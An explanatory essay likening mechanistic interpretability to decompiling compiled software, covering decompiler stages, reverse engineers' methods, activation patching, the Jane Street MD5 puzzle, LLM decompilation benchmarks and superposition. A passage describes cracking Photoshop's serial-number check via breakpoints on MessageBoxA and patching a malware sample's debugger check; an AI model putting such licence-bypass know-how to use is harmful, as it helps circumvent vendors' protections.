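# Reverse-engineering neural networks as decompiling a compiled program

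## Source code, binaries and the idea that weights are a compiled program

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network carries out. People in the field usually explain it by comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, a compiler turns it into a binary that a machine can run, and a reverse engineer who has only the binary tries to recover something a person can read. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* includes this comparison in its definition of the field, likening going from learned weights to algorithms people can follow to going from a compiled binary to source code. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described their goal in much the same way in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and admitted that they were still very far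 from reaching it for large models.

How far the comparison holds depends on what happens to ordinary software when it is compiled and then decompiled. A tiny program can show most of this.

### One function, compiled and decompiled

Source code is the form of a program that people write and edit. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor executes. Dive into Systems' *Diving into Assembly*, a chapter of an open textbook, follows this function in the language C:

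```c
int adder2(int a) {
    return a + 2;
}
```

The word `int` declares a whole number, and `a` is the programmer's name for it. In the textbook a comment above the function also explains in English what it does. The compiler turns all this into fifteen bytes, which make up seven instructions:

| Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `55` | `push %rbp` | saves the caller's place-marker |
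| `48 89 e5` | `mov %rsp,%rbp` | marks where this function's own memory begins |
| `89 7d fc` | `mov %edi,-0x4(%rbp)` | stores the argument in memory |
| `8b 45 fc` | `mov -0x4(%rbp),%eax` | loads it straight back |
| `83 c0 02` | `add $0x2,%eax` | adds two |
| `5d` | `pop %rbp` | restores the caller's place-marker |
| `c3` | `retq` | returns to the caller |

The names with a percent sign are registers, small storage units inside the processor. Nothing in the bytes marks `%edi` as the input or `%eax` as the answer. Compilers follow a convention, described in the Harvard CS 61 course notes *Assembly*, that on Linux the first argument arrives in `%rdi` and the result leaves in `%rax` (`%edi` and `%eax` are their lower halves). The detour through memory in the third and fourth rows is there only because the textbook's example was compiled without optimisation. An optimising compiler would drop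 it, and might well do the addition with an instruction meant for computing addresses, a practice *Assembly* also describes. So the same source can give quite different binaries.

Compilation has removed most of what the programmer wrote. The comment is gone, and the variable `a` has become a location four bytes below the place-marker. The only remaining evidence of its type is the compiler's use of 32-bit registers rather than 64-bit ones, and an unsigned integer would have produced the same fifteen bytes. Those bytes don't contain the name `adder2` either. The textbook's tools can still print it because the compiler leaves a separate list of names, called symbols, in the file. The processor doesn't use these names, and a utility called strip deletes the list. Nance and Eagle (2026) point out in *Reversing and Disassembly Tools* that a stripped program is smaller and behaves exactly as before.

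Longer programs also lose structure when compiled. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) shows two C loops that add the numbers from 0 to 9, one written with `for` and one with `while`, which compile to the same instructions. In an example from *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), the programmer defined a record type for points, but the binary doesn't contain that definition, and the decompiled version has two arrays of floating-point numbers instead. Optimisation can remove even more structure. The compiler may copy a function's body into every place that calls it, or write out a loop's repetitions one after another, so the programmer's function or loop no longer exists as a unit.

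Reverse engineers have two main tools for the way back. A disassembler produces the middle column of the table from the left one, which is mostly a matter of decoding. A decompiler attempts more. As Lacomis and colleagues describe the usual design, it translates the instructions into an intermediate language that does not depend on the processor, runs analyses over that to recover variables, types, functions and control flow, and prints the result as C-like code. For a stripped `adder2`, the free decompiler Ghidra would give roughly this:

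```c
int FUN_00400526(int param_1) {
    return param_1 + 2;
}
```

Both names are placeholders, the first made from the function's address in memory. The decompiled code keeps all the arithmetic. Hex-Rays, which makes a widely used commercial decompiler, says in *Introduction to Decompilation vs Disassembly* that such code is a fifth to a tenth as long as the disassembly.

Real decompiler output is harder to read. The security researcher Edward Schwartz shows Ghidra's output for a longer stripped function. The variables have names like `iVar1` and `piVar2`, the parameters have type `undefined8` (eight bytes of unknown type), and the code does not compile until one also exports Ghidra's own type definitions. A patient reader can still work out that the function compares two strings by the text after the last full stop in each, largely because the calls to standard library functions have kept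 their names.

Decompiling means producing readable code that behaves as a given binary does, not recovering the author's file. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 405 studies, reports that decompilers do not in general recover the unique original. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different sources compile to the same binary.

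Machine learning can predict some of the lost names. DIRE, a system built by Lacomis and colleagues, predicts the exact name the programmer chose up to 74.3 per cent of the time. Since the binary doesn't contain the names, DIRE relies on the naming habits of other programmers, which it learned from 164,632 binaries compiled from public C projects. Shimane and colleagues find that learned methods are concentrated in naming, tidying up output and translating whole programs in one step, while classical analysis still does most of the recovery of control flow. Kohli and colleagues warn that language models can write code that looks flawless but subtly changes what the binary did, so a decompiled program can become easier to read but less accurate.

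### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with a fixed layout, called its architecture, and adjustable numbers, called its weights. The numbers it computes while processing a particular input are its activations. A typical unit, or neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer. Training starts with random weights, measures the network's error on examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

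Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token there. This vector is the start of the residual stream. The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and every layer adds its output to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix turns the stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

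An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons like the one above and works on each position separately. Attention layers carry information between positions. Each contains several heads that work in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues write what a head adds at position *i* in a form like this:

`h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O · W_V · x_j`

Here `x_j` is the stream at position *j*, and `A_ij` is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, which the head computes afresh for each text from the contents of the two positions. The matrices `W_V` and `W_O` are weights that determine what the head reads from the stream at *j* and where it writes the result in the stream at *i*. Writing the head this way separates where it attends from what it copies, and Elhage and colleagues could describe a good part of the computation in models with one or two attention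 layers and no MLP layers. They had much less success with models that include MLP layers.

### Olah's table and the argument from dimensions

The fullest early statement of the comparison is an essay of June 2022 by Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. Olah helped to start the AI company Anthropic, and had been using a looser version for some time. In the 2021 podcast interview 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he likened neurons to variables or registers and weights to assembly instructions. The essay sets the pairs out in a table. They appear here with `adder2` alongside:

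| Ordinary software | Neural network | In the case of `adder2` |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Weights | the fifteen bytes |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | an x86-64 chip |
| Memory, the program's state | Activations of a layer | the registers and the stack |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron, or a direction in the activations | the four bytes at `-0x4(%rbp)` |

The second row may be the least obvious. The bytes `83 c0 02` mean "add two" only on a processor that decodes them that way, and a file of weights likewise does nothing without a layout that determines which number multiplies what. The table has no row for source code because, as Olah explains in a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, training goes straight from an objective to a set of weights, with nothing like source code in between.

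Olah uses the comparison to argue that understanding a network is possible in principle. `adder2` takes one 32-bit number, so it has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. With a second 32-bit argument, it would have the square of that, about 18 billion billion. The count grows exponentially with the number of input values, and networks take thousands of them. The number of possible 1,000-token texts drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 4,699 digits. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality and usually treat it as an obstacle to learning, since no training set could cover such a space. Olah points out that it is just as much an obstacle to understanding, since nobody could ever understand a large network if that meant knowing what it does case by case.

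But people understand programs with enormous input spaces all the time. To find out what `adder2` does, they read `a + 2`, which covers all 4.3 billion possible inputs, instead of testing each one. Reading can even reveal behavior that sampling would miss. If the input is the largest signed 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, the `add` instruction produces minus 2,147,483,647. Only two inputs overflow like this. A tester who picks numbers at random will almost certainly miss both, but anyone who knows the instruction can predict them.

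Olah explains programmers' success at understanding programs by the fact that code describes behaviour without its length exploding with the number of inputs. Weights are also a finite description, since together with the architecture they determine the network's output for every input. They are therefore a description of manageable size from which people could learn how the network behaves on any input, if they could understand it.

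The argument depends on that "if", which is in the original. It removes one reason to think the task is hopeless, that there are too many inputs to check. It gives no reason to think that a person could understand the weights of any particular network, since a finite description may still be impossible to follow.

A network can also be much larger than a typical program. Hex-Rays says a typical modern program contains 400 kilobytes to 5 megabytes of binary code. A hundred billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, forty thousand times the upper figure. Olah replies that compiled operating systems are also very large, and that people often do come to understand them eventually. In the talk, Olah uses the Linux kernel as the example, but admits to knowing little about reverse-engineering ordinary software and suspects that any interesting network is harder than the kernel. Olah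 hopes that the job is possible, though very hard, and that people can start with small parts and work outwards. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, the largest part that Olah counted as carefully understood had about 50,000 weights.

Olah argues that trying to understand a network only on realistic inputs, the set researchers call the data manifold, doesn't avoid this argument, because realistic inputs still vary in a huge number of ways. For example, any object could enter a photograph from any side, and each such change produces another realistic photograph. The approach is appealing because nearly all sequences of 1,000 tokens are gibberish and nearly all possible images are noise, and Olah says he was once quite invested in it.

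That seems right about photographs, though he offers it as an illustration and doesn't try to count the dimensions. It won't persuade someone who is content to understand a network on most realistic inputs and accept the risk on the rest. The 80,000 Hours interview has a better answer for that person. Testing covers only the cases that are in the dataset or that somebody thought to try, and with more capable systems Olah worries about the behaviour that nobody thought of.

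The essay also concludes from the table that weights, like the line `y = x + 5`, can't be understood without knowing what the variables stand for. Of the essay's conclusions from the table, this one has probably had the most influence on what researchers do. In the talk, Olah gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cars. Its incoming weights mean little as bare numbers, but once the neurons they come from are labelled as window and wheel detectors, the weights show that the car neuron responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. But activations, like a computer's memory, form a space with a great many dimensions. Reverse engineers cope with memory by dividing it into variables that they can think about one at a time, and Olah concludes that finding the equivalent pieces in a network is arguably the central task of the field.

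Variables are easier to find in compiled software because processors operate on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep each variable in one place. Olah suggests that a neuron's activation function has a similar effect, making the network more likely to represent one meaningful property with one neuron. Often this doesn't happen, partly because networks seem to represent more properties than they have neurons. The residual stream has no activation function to favour particular directions. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no more reason to treat its coordinates as variables than any other directions.

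### Decompiling a program that contains a network

Some researchers literally decompile neural networks, which is easy to confuse with the figurative sense. Companies often use a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or Glow to run a network on a phone or camera. The compiler turns the network's operations and weights into an ordinary executable. Security researchers then try to recover the network from that executable, mainly to show that a thief could do the same.

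Decompilers can accurately recover neural networks from compiled executables. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) presents BTD, a tool that recovered the models in 65 executables in 60 hours. For the image classifier VGG, it recovered more than 100 million weights, with an error rate under 0.1 per cent from the executable compiled with TVM and no errors from the one compiled with Glow. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) covers more compiler versions, processor types and models.

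NeuroDeX begins by running Ghidra on the executable, in which each function corresponds to one operation of the network or to several that the compiler has merged. A language model looks at the decompiled code and picks out the type of operation. Some settings are visible as constants: a repeated multiplication by 0.020408, which is 1/49, gives away an averaging window of 7 by 7. Others follow from arithmetic. In a convolution, an operation that slides a small window of weights over an image, the output height *O*, input height *I*, window size *K*, step *S* and padding *P* satisfy

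`O = floor((I + 2P − K) / S) + 1`

and NeuroDeX tries small values of *S* and *P* until the equation holds. It then runs the executable and records memory addresses. Where one operation's output address is another's input address, the two are connected. Finally it copies the weights out of memory and assembles everything as a model in PyTorch, a standard library for building networks. A single run on any trivial input is enough, because these networks execute every operation whatever the input is, a convenience that people who analyse ordinary programs do not have.

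Li and colleagues tested this on 96 executables made from 12 models. For the 88 with ordinary weights, the recovered models were nearly identical to the originals. For the other eight, whose weights the compiler had rounded to integers, the recovered model's first answer matched the executable's 72 per cent of the time on average.

This is a strong record for a decompiler, but the "source" it recovers is the PyTorch model, which for VGG16 means 41 operations and 138,357,544 weights. In the terms of Olah's table, NeuroDeX recovers the architecture and the binary, both of which mechanistic interpretability already has when it starts. The people who trained VGG16 had all of its weights but did not learn from them how the network distinguishes dog breeds.

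## How software is reverse-engineered, and which methods carry over to networks

NeuroDeX could start from readable C because Ghidra had already decompiled the executable. Ghidra follows much the same stages on any program. Some of these stages are unnecessary for a neural network, and one is far harder.

### The stages of a decompiler

A decompiler first has to work out which bytes are instructions, because executables also contain data, such as text and tables of addresses. x86 instructions also vary in length, so the meaning of a byte depends on where decoding starts. For example, `adder2` contains the bytes `e5 89 7d fc`. When decoding starts at the top of the function, they belong to two instructions that copy values. A disassembler that started at `e5` would instead print an instruction that reads from a hardware port, followed by a conditional jump back to it, which forms a loop the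 programmer didn't write.

Some disassemblers decode every byte in order and print nonsense when they reach data. Most decompilers start at the program's entry point and follow each jump and call to its target. They can miss code that the program reaches through an address it computes while running. C's `switch` statements often compile to jumps of this kind, so decompilers look for the typical layout of the address tables that compilers produce for them.

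Next comes the control-flow graph. The loop that Lacomis and colleagues used, which adds the numbers from 0 to 9, might compile to this:

```
        mov  $0, %eax
        mov  $0, %ecx
test:   cmp  $9, %ecx
        jg   done
        add  %ecx, %eax
        add  $1, %ecx
        jmp  test
done:   ret
```

The decompiler cuts the code into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor always enters at the top and leaves at the bottom. This code has four: the two `mov` instructions, the comparison and its jump, the additions and their jump, and the return. The decompiler then builds the control-flow graph by drawing arrows from each block to the blocks that can run next. The arrow from the additions back to the comparison creates a cycle.

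To recover variables, the decompiler traces each value from the instruction that writes it to the instructions that read it. It can't treat every register as a variable, because compilers reuse registers for unrelated values. Two instructions write to `%eax`, one before the loop and one inside it. The same addition may read either value, so the decompiler treats them as one variable.

A decompiler infers a value's type from how the program uses it. If the program uses a value as an address, the value is a pointer. The jump `jg` belongs to signed comparisons, so the counter here is a signed integer, which nothing in `adder2` could have revealed. Calls to known library functions reveal even more, since anything a program passes to `strlen` must be text. Di Federico (2026) announced in *What's new in the rev.ng decompiler* that this open-source decompiler now includes the parameter and return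 types of 600,000 such functions.

Finally, the decompiler matches parts of the graph to the shapes that C's constructs produce. A cycle with its test at the top becomes a `while` loop:

```c
int FUN_00400540(void) {
    int iVar1 = 0;
    int iVar2 = 0;
    while (iVar2 <= 9) {
        iVar1 = iVar1 + iVar2;
        iVar2 = iVar2 + 1;
    }
    return iVar1;
}
```

When no standard control structure fits, the decompiler falls back on `goto`, a jump to another line. Kohli and colleagues list unnatural `goto` statements among the things that make decompiled code hard to follow. An optimising compiler would probably compute the loop's sum in advance and produce a function that just returns 45, from which no decompiler could recover the loop.

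Someone who wants to understand a network can skip much of this work. The file stores each weight matrix under a label, so there is no code to separate from data, and the architecture supplies the graph of operations. But they still have to recover the variables, and a network has no calls to known library functions such as `strlen` to start from.

### Why exact recovery is impossible in general

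In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits every tool of this kind. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

To prove this, suppose a tool could always determine whether a program does the same thing as `adder2`. For any program *P* and input *x*, we could write a new program that runs *P* on *x*, ignores the result, and then returns `a + 2`. The new program behaves like `adder2` if *P* eventually stops on *x*, and never returns anything if *P* runs forever. We could therefore use the tool to determine whether *P* stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

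Perfectly separating code from data is also impossible in general. Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover whether the processor will ever execute a particular byte, because that isn't strictly a property of what the program computes. But the same trick works if the byte is placed right after *P*, because the processor then reaches it exactly when *P* halts.

Decompilers work anyway, because the theorem only rules out a tool that is right about every program. A tool may be right about most programs, give up on some, or treat both sides of a branch as possible when it can't tell which will run. Much of the translation also doesn't depend on what the program does overall. For example, `add $1, %ecx` becomes `iVar2 = iVar2 + 1` whether or not the program ever stops. Compilers also produce quite regular code, which makes decompiling easier.

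Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle for networks. A single pass through a transformer always ends after a fixed number of steps, and its numbers have finite precision, so one could in principle settle any question about it by trying every input. The obstacle is the one Olah started from, the sheer number of inputs. (A language model that keeps reading back its own output is different. If the text can grow without limit, the halting problem may return.)

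### What reverse engineers do all day

Reverse engineers seldom read a whole program, even after decompiling it. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) reports on 16 experienced reverse engineers who were observed recreating a recent project. The original projects had taken them from several hours to weeks. Nine resorted to reading line by line at some point, but the researchers saw nobody do this for more than 50 lines.

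Fifteen of the 16 participants began by listing the text in the binary and the library functions it calls. Seven also ran the program to see how it behaved. One of them got a pop-up about the limits of the free version and searched the binary for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the licence check nearby. Participants then skimmed the promising functions for what Votipka and colleagues call beacons, familiar patterns that suggest a purpose. One participant, working on a card game, noticed that an obscure function counted from 0 to 51, concluded that it involved a deck of cards, and moved on.

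Experiments mostly came later. Thirteen participants ran the code under chosen conditions to test a hypothesis, usually in a debugger, which pauses a running program and lets the user inspect or change its memory. A malware analyst whose sample checked for debuggers edited the check so that it always reported no debugger. Another analyst suspected that an encryption function was the cipher Blowfish, so he ran the malware and a public version of Blowfish on the same file of zeros and compared the results. Static analysis means studying code without running it, and dynamic analysis means studying it as it runs. The participants generally moved from static to dynamic analysis, then alternated between the two.

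Itay Yona, a reverse engineer, described the work similarly in a call that Nanda wrote up in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. A binary can take up hundreds of megabytes, and Yona tries to find the one function that matters while translating as few instructions as possible. He runs the program on many inputs, guesses how a programmer would have written it, and looks for inputs that would distinguish between his guesses.

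Yona's example is cracking Photoshop so that it no longer needs a serial number. Photoshop shows a pop-up when the number is wrong, and it creates pop-ups by calling the Windows function `MessageBoxA`. Yona would put a breakpoint, an instruction to pause, on every call to that function and then type in a wrong number. The program would pause at the call that creates the pop-up. He could then follow the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not finished, back to the code that checked the number.

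Nanda had assumed that reverse engineers aim to decompile everything, and was surprised to learn that they rarely try. Interpretability researchers who explain one behaviour of a model and ignore the rest are therefore doing what reverse engineers normally do. But Yona starts from a pop-up he has already seen, whereas Olah wanted to read weights to find behaviour that nobody has thought to look for, and localising helps much less with that.

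Yona also said that beginners get lost in details, while experts make educated guesses and look closely only at the parts that matter. One reader of the notes objected that experts first go through a stage of learning the details thoroughly, and that those who forget this give beginners bad advice, and Yona agreed. Nanda thinks most of interpretability is still at the stage of building intuitions from detailed work.

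A reverse engineer with nearly seven years in IT security complained instead that the notes overlook the tools. Before anyone looks at a large binary, a program like Ghidra may spend hours building graphs of it, and the manual work wouldn't be feasible without decades of work on such tools. He thought interpretability had more to learn from automated analysis, especially from the step that finds a familiar pattern in a graph and replaces it with a single labelled node. For instance, the pattern might be a long run of optimised instructions that just copies a piece of text. His view seems right, and it fits what Votipka and colleagues saw. Their participants could skip most of the code because a disassembler had already indexed it.

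### Breakpoints, idioms and their counterparts in networks

Most of these methods have a fairly obvious counterpart:

| Method in software | Counterpart in a network | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program on many inputs | Prompt the model | Unchanged |
| List text and library calls | See which output tokens a component favours | Mainly near the output |
| Pause and read memory | Record activations | Easy to do, hard to interpret |
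| Change a value during a run | Activation patching | Well, but the effects are a matter of degree |
| Recognise an idiom | Recognise a recurring circuit | By behaviour, not by exact match |
| Compare with a known implementation | Compare with a proposed algorithm | Only if somebody can propose one |

Activation patching requires two runs. In the first, a researcher gives the model the text "The capital of France is" and records the activations. In the second, the researcher gives it "The capital of Italy is" and replaces one activation, say the output of a single attention head at the last position, with the corresponding one from the France run. If probability shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that head's output carried information about the country. Repeating this for every head and position shows where the information matters.

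In Yona's Photoshop example, a single breakpoint triggers because the program makes only one of the calls. Every head in a transformer runs on every input, so there is no point in asking which one ran. Patching measures how much each head affects the output, and often several heads contribute. Researchers have also found backup heads, which contribute more when another head is removed. Ordinary programs rarely behave like this, and it means that a head with a small effect may still be important.

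Networks are in some respects easier to experiment on than software. Unlike some programs, they don't check for debuggers. A researcher can also use gradients to estimate how a small change to each activation would affect the output, covering all activations at once with little more computation than an extra run. No debugger offers anything similar for ordinary code.

Idioms are harder to carry over to networks. Two programs that contain the same library function, built with the same compiler, contain nearly the same bytes, so a tool can recognise the function by matching them. The best-known recurring circuit in transformers is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described. It finds an earlier copy of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If "dra" followed "Ghi" earlier in a text, the head raises the score of "dra" after another "Ghi". Researchers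 have found induction heads in many language models, but the weights differ from one model to the next, so they test for the behaviour instead. They feed in a random sequence twice and check which heads attend from each token to the one after its earlier copy.

They could design this test because they had already understood the circuit in small models. Nanda suggests doing the same for other behaviours by training the simplest model that shows the behaviour, working out how that model produces it, and looking for signs of the same mechanism in the real model. He describes a match as non-rigorous evidence.

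A match usually reveals more in software than in a network, as Yona's favourite clue shows. Most programs do little arithmetic on fractional numbers, so when Yona finds a block of it that the image-handling code calls, he is fairly confident that the block decompresses images. He can draw that conclusion because he knows the standard ways in which software stores an image and what programs do with one. Nanda calls this a big disanalogy because finding the representations in a network is very hard in itself. In a transformer, only the input tokens and the output scores have meanings fixed in advance. A researcher can record every number in a vector from the middle of the residual stream and still have no idea what any of them stand for, whereas someone who stops a debugger at a call to `strlen` knows what the argument is.

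### The Jane Street puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network, with all its weights, as a puzzle and asked people to work out what it did. The network takes a piece of text and returns a number, which is 0 for almost any input, including the sample "vegetable dog". The firm later described how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

Alex saw immediately that nobody had trained this network, because all the weights were whole numbers. He started at the end. The last two layers compare a 16-byte value *v*, which the earlier layers compute, with a fixed 16-byte value *x*. For each byte they calculate

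`ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)`

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the bytes are equal, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If *v* is larger by some whole number *k*, it gives (*k* − 1) − 2*k* + (*k* + 1) = 0, and if *v* is smaller, every term is zero. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the network returns 1 only when every byte matches. The designers had also made sure that gradients would be useless for finding such an input. Around almost any text the output is flat at 0, with no slope to follow.

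The rest of the network, with some 2,500 linear layers in all, was much harder. Alex treated it as a graph and simplified it, much as a compiler or decompiler would. He removed neurons that only passed a value along and merged neurons with identical inputs, which cut the graph from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. A solver for equations in whole numbers still didn't finish. He then worked out the range of values each neuron could take and used a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. In a day it went from 200,000 variables to 20,000, then stopped making progress.

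So Alex asked himself what somebody would hide in a puzzle like this. He reasoned that it had to be a function that is hard to run backwards, which suggested a hash function, the kind that turns any text into a short scrambled value. The widths of the layers followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. This clue was weaker than it seemed, because the function turned out to be MD5, which is usually described as having 64 steps. Alex identified it by running texts through the network and computing several hashes of the same texts with ordinary software. The MD5 hashes matched the values near the end of the network. The analyst who suspected Blowfish had used the same method.

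But the network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex had Gemini write an ordinary version of MD5, recorded the values of its variables, and searched the network's activations for the same values to find which neurons stood for which variables. He traced the error to the first seven layers, which compute the length of the text in bits and should spread it over four bytes. A length of 384 should become 128, 1, 0, 0, because 384 is 128 plus 1 times 256, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. The designers hadn't known about this bug, and anyone who had assumed the network computed MD5 exactly would have been wrong about its output for every text longer than 32 characters.

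Alex knew the whole algorithm but could not run it backwards. He found the winning input by trying pairs of English words, after replacing a list of the 10,000 most popular words with a longer one.

This was about as favourable a case as possible. The network was compiled, meaning that people had set its weights to carry out a known program. Its values were whole numbers, so Alex could simplify it without changing what it did, and they followed MD5's published format, so he had the standard representations that Yona relies on. Even so, he got stuck using static tools until he guessed the answer. A trained network won't usually have neurons that just pass on a value, and there may be no existing program to compare it with.

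### How well language models decompile software

*Using Recurrent Neural Networks for Decompilation* (Katz, Ruchti and Schulte, 2018) treated decompiling as translating short snippets of machine code into C, and scored the output by how closely it resembled the original C code. Researchers now care more about whether the code works. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) separates the share of outputs that compile from the share that also run and give the expected results on a set of tests.

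By the second measure, *SK2Decompile* (2025) reported 69 per cent on one collection of short programming exercises and 60 per cent on another, compared with 57 and 47 per cent for the general-purpose model GPT-5-mini. On the easier collection, SK2Decompile's score fell from 87 per cent for unoptimised code to 58 per cent at the highest level of optimisation. Some failures on tests like these are caused by flaws in the tests. *ExeBench-FHD* (2026) found that a popular test left out information that a real binary contains, such as stored constants. Adding this information raised GPT 6 Sol's success rate by up to 26.5 per cent on functions that use it. Kohli and colleagues ran a range of systems on 45,000 samples and found that the systems still do much worse when the original language isn't C.

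AI agents that can use a reverse engineer's tools now do far better than these figures suggest. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, so no model could have seen them in training. They compiled these into 262 binaries with six tasks each, such as decoding files in a private archive format. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5 per cent of the binaries on which it produced a gradable result. With no budget limit and its safety restrictions off, GPT-6 Astra solved 88 per cent on a single try and 99.2 per cent at least once in four tries. Nearly every agent used disassembly and decompilation, whatever its score, so Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) concludes that access to tools does not explain the differences between the models.

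Weaker models depended heavily on names. Stripping the symbols lowered the scores of the four weakest by 50 to 71 per cent but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. Familiarity with the program also helped. GPT-5.6 Sol needed ten minutes and about two dollars for a lightly modified version of the public compression program gzip. For a private compressor of realistic size, it needed an hour and a half and 31 dollars, and it failed on one of the eight versions. Spence and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise a program instead of analysing it. Even the private programs, though, were written by people in ordinary languages and compiled with ordinary compilers, so an agent this good with binaries may not be equally good with weights.

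*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack and Apple's Finder from the shipped binaries and the vendors' documentation.

Hobbyists who decompile old video games use a stricter standard, looking for C code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, describes giving difficult functions to AI agents and checking their attempts against the original until the match reaches 100 per cent. He also wants the code to look like something a programmer of the time would plausibly have written. A compiler can't check that, but it can confirm that the code is correct. No compiler turns a readable program into the weights that training produced, so anyone who decompiles a trained network has to compare its behaviour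 with the program's on a sample of inputs, and risks missing something like Alex's bug.

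## What counts as a variable in a network

A readable version of a network would need variables, but nothing marks them in a vector of several thousand numbers. In a binary, a variable is a stretch of memory that a person can understand on its own. A reverse engineer has to work out where each variable begins and ends, and then what it stands for.

In a compiled program, the instructions usually show where one variable ends and another begins. Suppose a function sets aside sixteen bytes, and one instruction loads the first eight into a floating-point register while another does integer arithmetic on the last four. The function then probably has two variables, a floating-point number and an integer, with four unused bytes between them. What the variables mean depends on how the program uses them. If it multiplies them and prints the result after "Total: $", they are probably a price and a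 quantity.

Some layouts make variables harder to identify. For example, a programmer can pack eight yes-or-no settings into one byte. But instructions that test a single bit reveal the packing, and changing one setting doesn't affect the other seven.

### Features, directions and neurons

The usual counterpart of a variable is a feature, a unit of meaning in the activations, which most researchers take to be a direction. In many models of word meaning, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", which suggests that one direction stands for gender. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

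`h = x_1·W_1 + x_2·W_2 + x_3·W_3 + …`

A feature is hard to define precisely. Olah's simplest definition is a meaningful property of the input that a person could put into words, but this leaves out properties people don't understand. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation divides, or as the properties that would each get their own neuron in a large enough network. He rejects the broad definition that any function of the input is a feature, because a detector of "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as a detector of cars. Bereska and Gavves add in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) that a feature can't be broken down into simpler independent factors.

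Researchers also need to know which directions to look at. The residual stream's coordinates aren't special, but the neurons of an MLP layer form a privileged basis, meaning the architecture treats those directions differently from others. Even so, many of these neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

Bereska and Gavves list three explanations for why features may not line up with individual neurons. Features may lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons. Noise during training may favor spreading each feature over several neurons. Or the network may store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In the first case, the right rotation would separate all the features. No rotation can do that for superposition, because a space can't have more directions at right angles to one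 another than it has dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn to store features this way. Their networks squeeze a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions with a matrix *W*, then try to recover it:

`x' = ReLU(WᵀW·x + b)`

The entries of `WᵀW` are the overlaps between the features' directions, and *b* is a bias, a number added to each reading before ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon.

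Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees gives an overlap of 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If the directions have length 1, a bias of −0.31 is just enough to remove the positive overlap. With each active feature set to 1, the network would read:

| Active features | Readings before bias and ReLU | Readings after |
|---|---|---|
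| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, the network detects the right feature, and slightly longer directions would bring its output from 0.69 back up to 1. The network also detects both features when two neighbours are active together. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, it misses both and detects feature 2, which is inactive.

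Superposition works because such collisions are rare. With five features, each active 5 per cent of the time and independently of the rest, two or more coincide on only 2.3 per cent of inputs, and about half of these coincidences involve neighbours. The share of inputs with a coincidence rises to 81 per cent if each feature is active half the time. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features of unequal importance that were nearly always active, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three.

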